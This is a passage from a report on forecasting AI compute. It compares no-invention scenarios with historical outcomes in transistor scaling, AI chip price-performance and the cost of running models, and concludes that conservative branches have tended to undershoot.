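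If spending grows by 70% a year, yearly compute purchases take 5.6 years to grow 100-fold in the main branch, instead of 5.0. With no new invention, they take 7.4 years.

### Where the rules would have misled

People who followed these rules in the past would often have been too pessimistic. A careful forecaster in 1971 could have listed the gate insulator as a mechanism and Mead's 5 nm as its limit. Taur's rule of thumb is that a transistor has to be 20 to 25 times as long as its insulator is thick, so the forecast would have been that transistors would stop shrinking at a length of 100 to 125 nm. By 2010 gates were 27 nm long. Silicon dioxide did have a limit, though it was less strict than Mead thought, and engineers then switched to a different material.

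The same thing would have happened with AI chips. A forecaster who wrote a no-invention branch for the P100 in 2016, and was somehow exactly right about transistors per dollar and clock frequency, would have projected a gain of

2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7

by 2025. The actual gain in 16-bit operations per dollar was about 24-fold. Nvidia added its circuits for multiplying tables of numbers the very next year, and a list of known mechanisms would have had no row for them.

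Caution about costs has had a similar record. In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues warned against assuming that the cost of running models would keep falling, partly because methods such as representing numbers with fewer bits were running into fundamental limits. They were right about the limits on bits, but the cost of reaching a given score kept falling about 13-fold a year on the benchmarks that Roodman and Bye studied. In the same essay, Narayanan and colleagues also warned against concluding that model scaling was over, and that warning has held up better.

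Optimists have made the opposite mistake, as the slipping half-pitch and the abandoned memory technologies show, but false alarms have been more common in the history of shrinking. The no-invention branch is therefore the one most likely to turn out too low, and a scenario builder shouldn't use it as the main forecast, though it is useful for comparison. In the example above, the main branch is 2.7 times as high, and that difference depends on designs not yet proven in the market or on lower prices.
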